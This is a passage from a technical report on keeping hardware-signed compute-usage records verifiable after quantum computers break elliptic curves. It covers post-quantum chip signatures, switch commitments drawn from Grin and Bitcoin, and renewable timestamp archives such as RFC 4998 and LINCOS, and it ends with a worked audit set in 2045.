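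*CNSA 2.0* allows LMS only for signing software and firmware, and the underlying NIST standard requires dedicated signing hardware that tracks used keys. This suits a manufacturer, which signs a few releases a year in a controlled facility. The accelerator only verifies those signatures, so it doesn't need a counter to track used keys.

SLH-DSA is a hash-based scheme that needs no counter. It has so many keys, 2⁶³ in the smallest version, that the signer can in effect choose one at random for each message. The keys at the bottom of its tree also remain secure if reused a few times. This design makes the signatures bigger, at least 7,856 bytes, and the smallest version needs about two million hashes to sign. An accelerator that signs once a day could do that much work. The NSA excludes SLH-DSA from CNSA 2.0, but Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends it in case somebody finds a way to break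 lattice-based schemes.

### How ML-DSA signs

ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, is based on lattices. Its private key consists of two lists of small numbers, *s* and *e*. The public key consists of a large random matrix A and

*t* = A*s* + *e*

where all arithmetic wraps around at 8,380,417. Without *e*, anyone could find *s* with ordinary algebra. With it, finding *s* amounts to finding an unusually short vector in a high-dimensional grid, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that, even on a quantum computer. (The "numbers" are really polynomials with 256 coefficients, which makes the scheme faster.)

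To sign a reading, the chip:

1. picks a random list *y* of moderately small numbers and computes *w* = A*y*;
2. hashes the reading together with the leading digits of *w* to get a challenge *c*;
3. computes *z* = *y* + *cs*;
4. publishes *z* and *c* if *z* passes certain checks, and otherwise starts again with a new *y*.

The verifier computes A*z* − *ct*, which equals *w* − *ce*. Because *ce* is small, the result has the same leading digits as *w*, so hashing those digits with the reading should give *c* again.

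The checks in step 4 protect the private key. Suppose *y* is a single number between −100 and 100, and *cs* is between −3 and 3. If the chip published *z* = 103, everyone would know that *cs* was 3. The chip therefore publishes *z* only if it lies between −97 and 97, where every value is equally likely whatever *cs* is. ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, takes about four attempts per signature on average.

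The list *z* takes up most of the signature. In ML-DSA-87 it has 1,792 numbers of 20 bits each, or 4,480 bytes. The challenge and some correction data add another 147 bytes, for a total of 4,627.

### Caliptra and post-quantum hardware

Caliptra is an open design for a chip's root of trust, the small block that starts first, holds the chip's secret identity and checks everything that loads after it. *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025) reports that AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others develop it jointly, and that version 1.0 is already in commercial data-centre chips. Version 2.0 adds ML-DSA for device identity and for signing measurements, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project. Caliptra also supports LMS, but only to check firmware. ABI Research reports that the design files for version 2.1 came out in October 2025.

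Adams Bridge is the circuit that runs ML-DSA. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives its area as 0.1096 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process, including a second algorithm for agreeing on encryption keys. That is about 3.4 times the area of Caliptra's P-384 circuit, but only about 1/7,400 of the 814-square-millimetre area of an H100. For signatures, the circuit supports only ML-DSA-87. It can regenerate the private key from a 32-byte seed each time it signs, so a chip needs to store only the seed, not the 4,896-byte key.

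*Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) gives a signing time of 61 microseconds for a signature that succeeds on the first attempt. The average signature takes about 139,000 clock cycles, or 0.23 milliseconds at the same clock speed, which is still negligible for one reading a day.

Much of the circuit's area protects against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures a chip's power use or radio emissions to work out its key. An operator is well placed to do this because it has the chips on its premises. Early attacks on Adams Bridge targeted an unprotected version, and Saarinen's talk examined how the design leaks and how to attack it. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues later tested the protected circuit with up to a million measurements and found no leakage of the simplest kind in its critical parts. An accelerator that signed only daily readings would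 give an attacker just 2,190 signatures to measure in six years. To keep the number low, the firmware should limit how often an operator can request other signatures from the same key.

A fixed circuit is also hard to repair, because a firmware update can't change it if researchers find a new leak. lowRISC, which works on the competing open design OpenTitan, chose instead to extend a programmable arithmetic engine, partly to limit the extra chip area.

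New hardware also needs a protocol that can carry post-quantum signatures. Data-centre components commonly identify themselves with SPDM, a standard from the industry group DMTF. Version 1.4, which PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management* dates to May 2025, was the first to support post-quantum signatures and key exchange. It supports both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures.

No clear public evidence shows that any accelerator on sale in 2026 has a post-quantum identity key. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM 1.1, which has no post-quantum signatures, even for the company's new NVLink6 switch and ConnectX-9 network chip. NVIDIA advertises hardware attestation for its Vera Rubin platform, which went into full production in 2026, but that alone doesn't show which signature scheme the GPU uses. NVIDIA also supports Caliptra, but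 a company can help develop a design without putting it in every product. Other manufacturers are also in transition. In 2025 an Intel executive described post-quantum resilience as a goal for "the coming years", according to StorageNewsletter.

### What the signatures would cost

The table gives the cost of the signatures alone for the reference fleet's 219 million readings.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | All readings |
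|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 49 | 96 | 21 GB |
| LMS, 32,768 keys | 48 | 1,620 | 355 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 1.0 TB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 32 | 7,856 | 1.7 TB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest at the highest security level | 64 | 29,792 | 6.5 TB |

The fair comparison for ML-DSA-87 is with the last row, because both are designed for NIST's highest security level. The smallest SLH-DSA version is designed for the lowest level, which still no known attack can break.

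Storage isn't a serious obstacle. Even 6.5 terabytes fits on one hard disk, a negligible expense for a fleet that would cost billions of dollars. Attaching the full certificate chain to every reading would add about 7.9 terabytes, because five ML-DSA-87 certificates take up at least 36 kilobytes, but storing each certificate once avoids nearly all of this. Checking the signatures would also take little compute, since a single Adams Bridge circuit could verify all 219 million in about two hours.

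The area and signing time are just as manageable. Changing the hardware takes longer, because a manufacturer has to add the new block to a future product, test it and create a new root key, and operators then have to replace their old chips.

Designers should have the chip sign the commitment instead of the bare count. If the chip signs the bare count, zero-knowledge proofs could require a lot of computation. To keep the count private, the operator would have to prove that each hidden signature is valid, and the proof would have to reproduce all the hashing and matrix arithmetic of ML-DSA verification, up to 219 million times.

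### Signing with two schemes

During the transition, a chip can sign each reading with both P-384 and ML-DSA-87. A forger then has to break both, if verifiers *require* both. If a verifier accepts either one, the forger only has to forge the P-384 signature. Valsorda similarly argues that certificate authentication is secure only once a system trusts no vulnerable keys. The root and factory authorities therefore need two keys as well.

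The second signature adds only 96 bytes to ML-DSA's 4,627. In 2024 DMTF's SPDM working group looked at draft standards for two ways to link the signatures, which were combining both schemes in one composite signature and pairing separate certificates (*SPDM WG Plan of Support for Post Quantum Crypto (PQC) in SPDM*, 2024). Composite signatures are safer for an archive because nobody can separate the halves and present one as a complete signature.

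P-384 protects against a mistake in new ML-DSA hardware or a sudden advance in attacks on lattices, but only until quantum computers can break it. For a record that has to last 20 years, a hash-based signature is a better complement to ML-DSA. Signing every reading with both ML-DSA-87 and the smallest SLH-DSA version would take 2.7 terabytes. It would take less storage to include in each reading the hash of the same chip's previous one, so that a signature on the latest reading covers all the earlier ones. Each chip would then need an SLH-DSA signature only once a quarter, or 2.4 million signatures and 19 gigabytes for the whole fleet.

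### Chips already sold

An operator can't replace a fused key, but NVIDIA might be able to add another key through a firmware update. The GPU would generate an ML-DSA key in software and sign the new public key with its P-384 key. The regulator would have to record all the new public keys before the break, because afterwards anyone could forge the P-384 signatures. The new public keys would take up 259 megabytes for the reference fleet. Software would be fast enough for one signature a day, but the security processor might not have enough protected memory. The hardware would also continue to check firmware with its original signature scheme. If that scheme failed, counterfeit firmware could use or steal the new key, and the operator could backdate readings.

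The server that holds the GPU could add a signature instead. *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (Milburn, 2026) reports that the latest TPM specification includes ML-DSA. Most servers would need a new TPM, since Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. A TPM also cannot check the GPU's count, so after the break it would sign a forged reading just as it would a genuine one. However, it can include its own clock reading in what it signs, which would make a late forgery easier to detect.

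The cheapest protection, which needs no new hardware or help from NVIDIA, is for the operator to send the regulator a daily hash covering all of the fleet's signed readings. The regulator keeps each hash with evidence of when it arrived. Six years of 48-byte hashes take up about 105 kilobytes. Once a quantum computer can break P-384, a forger could still produce valid signatures, but couldn't make a false reading match a hash that the regulator already held.

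## Switch commitments in confidential cryptocurrencies

A dated hash of the signed readings protects old signatures, but it doesn't stop an operator from opening the commitments in those readings to different counts. Developers of cryptocurrencies that hide payment amounts faced this problem years ago, because their ledgers are public and permanent, and somebody may want to spend money decades after its commitment entered the ledger. They solved it by tying each commitment to a hash, and a simple version of this solution works for compute records.

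### The Mimblewimble poll

Grin is a cryptocurrency based on Mimblewimble, a design that stores every amount as a Pedersen commitment. On 3 May 2017 a pseudonymous Grin developer, Igno, in *[POLL] Perfectly hiding vs perfectly binding*, asked readers of the project's mailing list whether they would rather keep perfect hiding or perfect binding if quantum computers arrived. Igno pointed out that developers can't take back a published ledger, although they can replace an algorithm.

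The mathematician Andrew Poelstra (2017) first replied in favour of binding that no computer could break, because users would want assurance that nobody had created money. With Pedersen commitments, nobody could check this once their binding was broken, even by opening every commitment and adding up the amounts.

Four days later Poelstra reversed his position. In Mimblewimble the random value in a commitment is also the key for spending the coins, so an attacker who could compute discrete logarithms could steal them. Preventing that attacker from creating new coins seemed of doubtful value. Poelstra also quoted the developer Peter Todd: "it's easy to replace lost money but impossible to replace lost privacy".

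John Tromp voted for binding. In his reply (2017), he worried mainly about a breakthrough on ordinary computers, because the public can see big quantum projects but may not see a mathematical discovery. The December 2026 announcements, which reportedly came about two months after the first discovery, make this argument look stronger than it did at the time. Binding won five votes to three in Igno's final tally (2017), but Igno hadn't promised to follow the majority, and Grin kept Pedersen commitments.

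Poelstra's arguments for hiding are weaker for compute records. The random values in a compute record aren't spending keys, so no one can use them to steal anything. Poelstra also accepted that exposing old enough data does little harm in some settings, and gave trade secrets as an example. Daily compute counts are trade secrets of this kind, unless they still matter to a foreign state 20 years later.

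### From a second point to a hidden hash

Ruffing and Malavolta (2017), in *Switch Commitments*, proposed the switch commitment, an ElGamal commitment (*m*G + *r*H, *r*G) that can be checked in two ways. Until an announced date, everyone checks only the first point, which is an ordinary Pedersen commitment and works with Bulletproofs. After that date, everyone checks both points, and only one value of *m* can pass.

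A dishonest user might try to publish a false second point in advance. In the toy group of 101 points with H = 17G, the commitment to 60 with randomness 25 is 81G, and the second point should be 25G. A user who published 3G instead would pass the early check with 60 and the later check with 30. But the false point is 25G + 30 × (1/17)G, so in general, where H = *a*G, the user has to know the point (1/*a*)G. Nobody knows a practical way to compute that point from G and H without first finding *a*.

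Ruffing (2019), in *Cryptography for Bitcoin and Friends*, calls this property everlasting binding. If the creator of a commitment couldn't compute discrete logarithms when making it, nobody can later open it to a different number under the full check, however much computing power they have. The proof gets weaker as the number of permitted amounts grows, so Ruffing recommends slightly larger parameters. A compute total of up to 10¹⁴ units allows about 2⁴⁷ amounts.

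The drawback is that an ElGamal commitment reveals its number after the break. During the 2017 poll, Poelstra (2017) described a compromise from a conversation with Ruffing and two other developers. The user publishes *m*G + *r*H with a hash of the ElGamal commitment's second point, and reveals that point only if the currency's rules later require it. Users who wanted permanent secrecy could publish gibberish instead of the hash, accepting that they might lose their coins.

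Grin adopted this idea with a 160-bit hash, but Ruffing (2017), in *Re: Hashed switch commitments*, noticed that an attacker could test guesses of the committed value against the published hash after the break. In the toy group, the attacker guesses 60, subtracts 60G from 81G and divides the remaining 21G by 17 to get 25G. The hash of 25G matches the published hash, so the guess is right. A guess of 30 leads to 3G, whose hash doesn't match.

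Ruffing's remedy was to include a secret 256-bit random value in the hash, so that nobody can test a guess without knowing that value. Antioch, a Grin developer, wrote code for this in *Re: Hashed switch commitments*, with a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte random value that the wallet could regenerate from its own seed. Grin later removed the hashes because, according to Tari Labs, they added complexity, took up space and let users store arbitrary data in them.

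Ruffing, in *switch commitments (again)*, then proposed a version that needs no extra space, based on an idea from the Bitcoin developer Pieter Wuille. The user picks a random *r*′ and computes

*r* = *r*′ + hash(*m*G + *r*′H, *r*′G)

C = *m*G + *r*H

The ledger contains only C, which looks like any other Pedersen commitment and works with the same Bulletproofs. The two points inside the hash form an ElGamal commitment to the same number.

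Suppose *m* = 60 and *r*′ = 5. The inner ElGamal commitment is (44G, 5G). If its hash is 20, then *r* = 25 and C = 81G, as before. After the switch date, the owner reveals (44G, 5G). Anyone can hash the pair to get 20, check that 44G + 20H = 81G, and from then on use the pair as an ElGamal commitment.

Grin uses this version, according to its *Introduction to Switch Commitments*. Wallets calculate the random value this way, and the network still checks only the Pedersen commitment. If discrete logarithms came under threat, Grin could tighten its rules to require the hidden pair. Owners would then have to either reveal it, exposing their most recent amounts to anyone who can compute discrete logarithms, or abandon the money. Ruffing's thesis describes a third option, a quantum-resistant zero-knowledge proof that the old commitment and a new one contain the same amount.

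### How strongly the hidden hash binds

Before the switch, Grin's commitments are only as binding as ordinary Pedersen commitments. After it, a cheater trying to open C as 30 must find an *r*′ for which *r*′ plus the hash equals 3. Each *r*′ gives an unpredictable hash, so even a cheater who knows the discrete logarithm of H can only keep trying values.

Ruffing's thesis makes the stronger claim that a second opening almost certainly doesn't exist, so even unlimited computing power couldn't find one. The proof appears to contain a mistake. It assumes that choosing a new amount determines *r*′, but the amount determines only the sum of *r*′ and the hash. A 256-bit curve has about 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *r*′, each with about a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of working, so a second opening probably exists. Finding it with Grover's algorithm would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

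That agrees with the estimate of 2¹²⁶ steps in *Consider Switch commitments for future supply security* (tevador, 2022) for the slightly smaller group that the currency Monero uses. Hashing only the second point would reduce this to 2⁹⁴, because the attacker could then pick *r*′ first and keep trying until the resulting amount fell in the permitted range. The hash should therefore include both points. The commitment is secure in practice, but its security depends on the hash function, unlike that of the original pair of points.

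Another Monero developer objected that switch commitments would be pointless without similar protection against spending the same coin twice, and that the combined design would need its own security proofs. Compute records avoid much of this difficulty because readings are not spent, and each one has a serial number and a date.

### Commitments made after the break

A switch commitment made after the break can still deceive someone who applies only the early check. Suppose a chip has counted 60 and the operator already knows that H = 17G. The operator builds a switch commitment C to 30, with a proper hidden hash, then computes the random value that makes C look like a Pedersen commitment to 60 and gives that value to the chip. The chip checks the Pedersen formula and signs. Years later the operator reveals the hidden pair, and C opens as 30 under the stricter rule.

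A currency therefore has to switch before the break. As tevador observes, the developers probably won't know when the break happens, so they need to switch early. *Post-quantum Turnstile Design for Carrot/FCMP++ Enotes*, jeffro256's related plan for moving old Monero coins to new cryptography, likewise assumes that nobody with a quantum computer created the old coins.

A chip could prevent the deception by checking the hidden hash before it signs. An operator would then need two different numbers that both pass the full check for the same C. Every attempt gives an unpredictable point on the curve, so finding such a pair amounts to finding two inputs with the same hash, even if the operator knows *a*.

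Hopwood and Grigg (2025) make this argument for the currency Zcash in *Quantum Recoverability*. In their design, the random value in each commitment is a hash of a secret seed and the payment details, including the amount. There are about 2²⁵³ possible hashes, so an ordinary computer would need around 2¹²⁶ attempts to find two that match. Parts of the draft's argument for security against quantum attackers are unfinished. Hopwood and Grigg describe the change as a way to recover funds later and say it doesn't make today's payments quantum-resistant.

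A more complete proof exists for Taproot, a Bitcoin feature that came into use in November 2021. A Taproot output is a single curve point

Q = P + hash(P, *t*)G

where P is a public key and *t* is a hash that commits to alternative conditions for spending the money. The owner can spend by signing with the key for Q, or by revealing P and *t* and meeting one of the conditions. A quantum computer could forge the signature, so Bitcoin may one day have to disable the first method. The question is then whether a quantum attacker could also make Q fit conditions that its creator never chose.

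Ruffing (2025) proves limits on the chance of this in *The Post-Quantum Security of Bitcoin's Taproot as a Commitment Scheme*. The proof covers attackers who already have a quantum computer when they create Q, and it treats the hash function as a black box that they can query in superposition. In *Taproot is post-quantum secure when restricted to script-path spends* (2025), a summary for Bitcoin developers, Ruffing writes that a 50% chance of success would take at least 2⁸¹ hash evaluations. If each machine could do only 2²⁰ evaluations in a row, the attacker would need 2⁹² machines.

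The figure of 2⁸¹ is below the 2¹²⁸ that most post-quantum designs aim for, but it is a lower limit on the number of hash evaluations, and the best known attacks run on ordinary computers once all the resources they need are counted. Even at a very optimistic rate of one evaluation per microsecond, a single machine would need about 77 billion years to do 2⁸¹ evaluations.

Taproot commits to spending conditions instead of amounts, so its exact figures don't apply to compute records. But it shows that a curve point can remain binding after quantum computers break elliptic-curve cryptography if its creator had to build a hash into it and every verifier checks that hash.

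### Adding a hash to a compute record

An operator could use Grin's method without using extra storage, but only for new commitments. Because the hidden hashes can't be added together as Pedersen commitments can, an operator proving a quarter's total after the switch would have to reveal the hidden pair for every reading, about nine million in all.

It is simpler to go back to a separate hash, as in Grin's early versions. Beside each commitment C = *m*G + *r*H, the operator publishes

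D = hash(*m*, *r*, *s*)

where *s* is a fresh 256-bit random value. The operator does this for every reading and for each quarterly total. An inspector who later needs the exact total asks for *m*, *r* and *s*, hashes them, compares the result with D, and checks that *m* and *r* open C.

Suppose the operator published C, D and a range proof in 2028, before anybody could compute discrete logarithms, and reveals the opening in 2045. If it matches D, the inspector can reason as follows:

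1. Nobody can find different values that give the same D, so the operator revealed the values that went into the hash.
2. D existed in 2028, so the operator knew this opening of C in 2028.
3. The range proof also existed in 2028, so the operator knew an opening of C within the limit at that time.
4. If those two openings had been different, the operator could have calculated the discrete logarithm of H from them, which nobody could do in 2028.
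5. The revealed opening is therefore the one that the range proof concerned.

The chips' signatures from 2028 connect this opening to the measured counts, as they do with a range proof alone. A dishonest operator in 2045 can still compute an opening of C to a smaller number, but that opening won't match D.

Steps 2 to 4 depend on D having been created before the break. An operator who creates D afterwards can hash whichever opening is convenient, so D, like the range proof and the signatures, needs reliable evidence of its date.

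The operator must also store the openings securely for as long as the record has to last. At 8 bytes for each count and 32 each for *r* and *s*, the openings for the reference fleet's readings take up about 16 gigabytes. If the operator loses them, D is useless, because nobody can recover them from a hash.

Without the extra random value *s*, a rival could repeat the attack on Grin by computing the discrete logarithm of one chip's commitment and then testing every possible count for that day against D. The testing would take an ordinary computer minutes, but with *s* the rival would also have to search 2²⁵⁶ values for every guess.

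The operator might still publish gibberish in place of D. In a currency this harms only the owner of the coins, but in a compute record it destroys evidence that a regulator may need. The regulator could treat a missing or unusable opening as a violation, and have an auditor check a random sample of readings before the break. If 1% of the hashes were gibberish, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. It would be better for new chips to compute D themselves and sign it together with C. If that signature were quantum-resistant, D would still fix the count even in readings made after the break.

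For the reference fleet's 219 million readings, the hashes take up 7 gigabytes and increase the public record from 21 to 28 gigabytes. The 24 hashes for the quarterly totals add 768 bytes. The operator could instead combine each day's hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. The published roots would take up about 70 kilobytes over six years, but opening one reading would require 17 more hashes, or 544 bytes.

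| Method | Extra public storage | Can the operator add it to old commitments? | Are the counts safe after the break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the second ElGamal point | 7 GB | Yes, before the break | No |
| Put a hash inside the random value | None | No | Yes, until the operator reveals the hidden pair |
| Publish a hash beside the commitment | 7 GB, or 70 kB with daily trees | Yes, before the break | Yes, until the operator reveals the opening |

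The separate hash is the best choice for fleets already in service. It needs no change to the chips, and an operator who still has the openings could publish hashes for several years of old readings in one day.

The added hash can't make new range proofs trustworthy. Suppose that in 2045 an investigator wants to know whether the 2028 total was also below a stricter limit, and the operator doesn't want to reveal the total. A new Bulletproof would still be worthless, because it would concern only C, not D. The operator would have to open the commitment to the total or prove in zero knowledge that the number inside D is below the new limit. That proof would have to reproduce the hash calculation and use a method that doesn't depend on discrete logarithms.

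## The LINCOS archive and the renewal of dated evidence

An old chip signature, range proof or added hash is useful after the break only if an inspector can show that it existed before then. A timestamp can show this, but most timestamps are digital signatures and can fail for the same reason as the records they protect. Archives therefore put a new timestamp on the old one while the old one is still reliable. LINCOS, a storage system that researchers in Germany and Japan presented in 2017, does this without revealing the documents to the timestamp service.

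### Linked timestamps

To get a simple timestamp, a client sends a document's hash to a timestamp service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The service never sees the document and doesn't have to store anything, but it could sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta solved this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) by linking each timestamp to the one before it.

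Suppose a fleet operator makes request number 42 and a competitor makes request number 43. The competitor's certificate contains the operator's hash, along with a hash of the earlier links. To help the operator swap in a false file later, the service would have to change a certificate the competitor already holds. It also can't issue a certificate dated next week, because that would have to contain requests that haven't arrived yet. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of fake clients longer than any inspector would follow.

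Haber and Stornetta note that the links fix the dates even without the service's signature. Linked timestamps can therefore stay reliable after elliptic-curve signatures become forgeable, as long as the hash function remains secure and enough clients keep their certificates.

A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, showed how timestamps can extend the life of a signature. If a service timestamps a document and its signature, the signature remains good evidence even after someone learns to forge that kind of signature, because the timestamp shows that it existed when only the real signer could have made it. The same reasoning applies to timestamps, so an archive can renew them indefinitely.

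### Renewing a signature scheme and renewing a hash function

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) turned these ideas into an internet standard, RFC 4998, for archives that may have to keep signed documents for 30 years or more. The archive hashes many documents into one Merkle tree and gets a timestamp only for the root. The reference fleet would need one timestamp a day, or 2,190 in six years, each covering 100,000 readings.

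If the signature scheme behind the timestamps is about to fail, the archive uses *timestamp renewal*. It hashes the old timestamps and gets a new timestamp on the result, made with a stronger signature scheme. The archive doesn't need to access the readings, and one new timestamp can cover all 2,190 old ones.

If the hash function is about to fail, the archive needs *hash-tree renewal*. The archive hashes every reading again with a new function, combines each result with a hash of that reading's earlier evidence, and gets a timestamp for a new tree. For the reference fleet, this means processing 28 gigabytes of public records, including the added hashes. An ordinary computer could do this in minutes, but only if the regulator had kept the records themselves and not just the daily hashes.

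In their 1991 paper, Haber and Stornetta overlooked the need to hash the documents again when renewing timestamps, and Bayer and colleagues corrected the mistake. Suppose an old timestamp covers a reading of 60, and somebody later finds a reading of 30 with the same hash under the old function. The old timestamp then matches both readings, and so would a new timestamp over the old one alone. A new timestamp that also covers a hash of the original reading, made with a new function, matches only 60.

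Since hash functions should remain secure after quantum computers break elliptic curves, that break alone requires only timestamp renewal. Software for both kinds of renewal already exists. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, a page in the documentation for the Bouncy Castle cryptography library, lists separate functions for them.

The standard is less suitable for secret data. An operator could timestamp its encrypted openings, but Gondrom and colleagues warn that a dishonest owner may later be able to choose a different key that decrypts the same file to something else. The archive also can't switch to stronger encryption without losing the proof, because the timestamp covers the exact encrypted file.

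### How LINCOS keeps documents secret

Renewal works for evidence but not for secrets somebody has already copied. *LINCOS* (Braun, Buchmann and colleagues, 2017) therefore combines renewable evidence with secrecy that doesn't depend on an attacker's computing power.

LINCOS never sends the timestamp service a hash of the document, since a hash might one day reveal something about its contents. It sends a perfectly hiding commitment instead. A perfectly hiding commitment can't bind forever, so the owner also has to renew the commitments. For a document *d*, the owner makes

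*c*₀ = commit(*d*), with random value *r*₀

*c*₁ = commit(*d*, *r*₀), with random value *r*₁

*c*₂ = commit(*d*, *r*₀, *r*₁), with random value *r*₂

and gets a timestamp for each. Every new commitment uses a scheme that should outlast the previous one. It includes the old random values to show that the owner already knew how to open the earlier commitments.

An operator can add a hash, D = hash(*m*, *r*, *s*), to a compute record. This hash has the same form as *c*₁ and covers both the count and the random value of the old Pedersen commitment, so publishing D amounts to renewing the commitment with a hash function.

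Geihs (2018), in *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality*, found that ordinary binding isn't enough to prove this kind of renewal secure, because a cheater might wait decades, until the old scheme has failed, to produce a second opening. The proof therefore needs the stronger assumption that anyone who publishes a commitment already knows what is in it. The same assumption underlies the argument that an operator who published D in 2028 must have known the opening then. The assumption is reasonable for a good hash function, and Geihs doesn't describe an attack that works when a scheme has only ordinary binding.

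LINCOS stores the document and the random values by secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that a set number of them can recover it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Its test system used four shares, any three of which were enough. For example, to share the number 60 with all arithmetic wrapping around at 101, the owner picks two random numbers, say 20 and 7, and computes

*f*(*x*) = 60 + 20*x* + 7*x*²

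The shares are *f*(1) = 87, *f*(2) = 27, *f*(3) = 82 and *f*(4) = 50. Three shares determine the whole formula. The first three give 3 × 87 − 3 × 27 + 82 = 262, which wraps around to 60. With only two shares, every number from 0 to 100 is still equally possible.

An attacker might still break into one storage site after another over many years, so the owner regularly replaces all the shares with new ones that can't be combined with the old.

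The shares must also stay secret on their way to the storage sites. LINCOS encrypts them with one-time pads, which are random keys that are as long as the message and used only once. It creates the keys by quantum key distribution (QKD), which sends light signals that an eavesdropper can't measure without disturbing them. QKD doesn't require a quantum computer and is secure even against an attacker who has one.

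### What the test measured

Braun and colleagues simulated 100 years of storage, from 2016 to 2116, using the Tokyo QKD Network for the secret channels. They renewed timestamps and shares every two years and commitments every ten.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence per document after 100 years | about 500 kilobytes |
| Random values per document after 100 years | at most 1 kilobyte |
| Time to check all the evidence | about 10 seconds on a 2.9 GHz processor |
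| Speed of the secret channels | 40 kilobits per second |
| Time to create enough key for a 1-gigabyte share | 2.3 days |
| Most data the system could reshare every two years | 158 gigabytes |

The test measured performance and did not assess resistance to quantum computers. It used RSA signatures and Pedersen commitments through 2116, with keys that grew from 2,048 bits to 5,120 or more. Shor's algorithm breaks both schemes, but the design lets the owner replace them. If each of about 50 timestamps carried three of the smallest SLH-DSA signatures (one for the timestamp and two for certificates), the signatures would take up about 1.2 megabytes. Geihs also describes a commitment scheme by Halevi and Micali that relies only on a hash function for binding and hides the committed data almost perfectly, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Its commitments can't be added together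 as Pedersen commitments can, but an archive doesn't need that property.

For a compute record, only the openings need secret storage. The reference fleet's openings total 16 gigabytes. At the Tokyo network's speed, creating the keys to distribute them would take about 37 days, and each resharing would take about 74 days. If the operator sent each day's openings separately, creating the keys would take 24 minutes a day.

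QKD is probably unnecessary here, because an operator could have a courier carry a disk of random keys to each storage site once a year. Braun and colleagues mention couriers as the traditional way to deliver one-time pads. QKD is also limited in range and speed. The longest link in the Tokyo network was 90 kilometres and one of the two slowest, at 10 kilobits per second. To cover longer distances, the network passes keys through intermediate stations, and anyone who controlled a station could read them.

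LINCOS also handles each document separately, which would be slow for 219 million readings. *ELSA* (2018), a later system from the same group, uses vector commitments to cover many small items with one timestamp. Geihs reports that ELSA was about ten times as fast as LINCOS in a simulation with 12,000 items of 10 kilobytes each over 100 years. A compute record's daily trees give a similar saving.

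*PROPYLA* (2017) also hides which items the owner looks up and when. This could matter if a rival could learn something from an operator's sudden interest in one quarter. The paper's description of commitment renewal contained an error, corrected in 2018, so renewal procedures need independent checking before anyone relies on them. *Long-term secure distributed storage using quantum key distribution network with third-party verification* (Fujiwara, 2021) went further and proposed integrity checks that don't depend on limits to an attacker's computing power.

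### An audit in 2045

Suppose an operator's chips sign their readings with P-384 in 2027. The operator publishes the commitments, the added hashes and a range proof for each quarter, and a timestamp service dates and signs each day's file, also with P-384. In 2029 the regulator gets a new timestamp covering all the old ones, signed with the hash-based scheme SLH-DSA. In 2032 somebody breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, and in 2045 an auditor opens the file.

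The auditor works backwards from the newest timestamp, whose signature scheme has to be secure in 2045. Each older scheme only has to have been secure when the next timestamp was added.

| What the auditor checks | What has to be true | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The 2029 timestamp and its SLH-DSA signature | Nobody can forge SLH-DSA signatures in 2045 | Everything it covers existed in 2029 |
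| The 2027 timestamp and its P-384 signature | Nobody could forge P-384 signatures in 2029 | The day's file existed in 2027 |
| The 17 hashes that connect a reading to the day's root | The hash function is still secure in 2045 | The reading was in that file |
| The chip's P-384 signature | Nobody could forge P-384 signatures in 2027 | The chip signed this commitment |
| The quarter's range proof | Nobody could compute discrete logarithms in the commitments' group in 2027 | The total was within the limit |
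| The opening of the total, if the operator reveals it | It matches both C and D | The exact total |

The auditor also needs trustworthy copies of the timestamp services' public keys, and the certificates and revocation lists from the time of each timestamp. RFC 4998 requires archives to preserve this material, because the services may have closed by 2045.

In this example, the 2029 timestamp matters most. If the archive had lost the 2027 one, the auditor would still know that the signatures and proofs existed three years before the break, and the chips' signed readings include their own dates.

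Repeated renewal weakens the evidence very little. Geihs proved that an attacker's chance of forging a chain of timestamps is at most the sum of the chances of breaking each service's signatures while they were in use. With ten services, the maximum chance of forgery is ten times that with one, which is still negligible when the chance for each service is around one in 2¹²⁸.

### If the break was earlier and secret

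Suppose the operator went over the limit in 2027, secretly gained access to a quantum computer in 2028, and wants to hide the excess before the 2029 renewal. Everyone else thinks elliptic curves are safe until 2032. The operator can hide it by computing two discrete logarithms, one between the public points of the Pedersen commitments and one for the timestamp service's P-384 key. Google's assumed machine could compute both in about two hours.

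The operator keeps the chips' signed commitments unchanged and computes false openings for them. It then replaces the added hashes and the range proof with ones that match the false openings, forges 2027 timestamps for the altered files and submits everything for renewal. The service that issues the 2029 timestamp is honest, but it cannot tell that the files are a year or two newer than they appear.

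In 2045 every signature and hash in the file passes. But the link between the 2027 and 2029 timestamps has failed, because somebody could already forge P-384 signatures when the 2029 timestamp was added. The SLH-DSA signature is genuine but covers a forged record. If the auditor later learns about the 2028 machine, the 2029 timestamp shows only that the file existed a year after the break. An honest operator's evidence would lose its value too, because the auditor couldn't distinguish it from a forgery.

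Gondrom and colleagues anticipated that an algorithm might fail before the public knew. They recommend keeping at least two evidence records in parallel, with different hash functions and with timestamp services that use different signature schemes, so that a forger would have to break every record.

The regulator should also use SLH-DSA timestamps from the first day instead of waiting until 2029. Signatures for six years of daily timestamps would take up only 17 megabytes. The operator in this example could not then have forged the 2027 timestamps. But no later timestamp can help if somebody could already break the curve when the operator made the record, and the reported weakness in elliptic curves makes that a real possibility for records made in 2027.

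### Publishing the hashes

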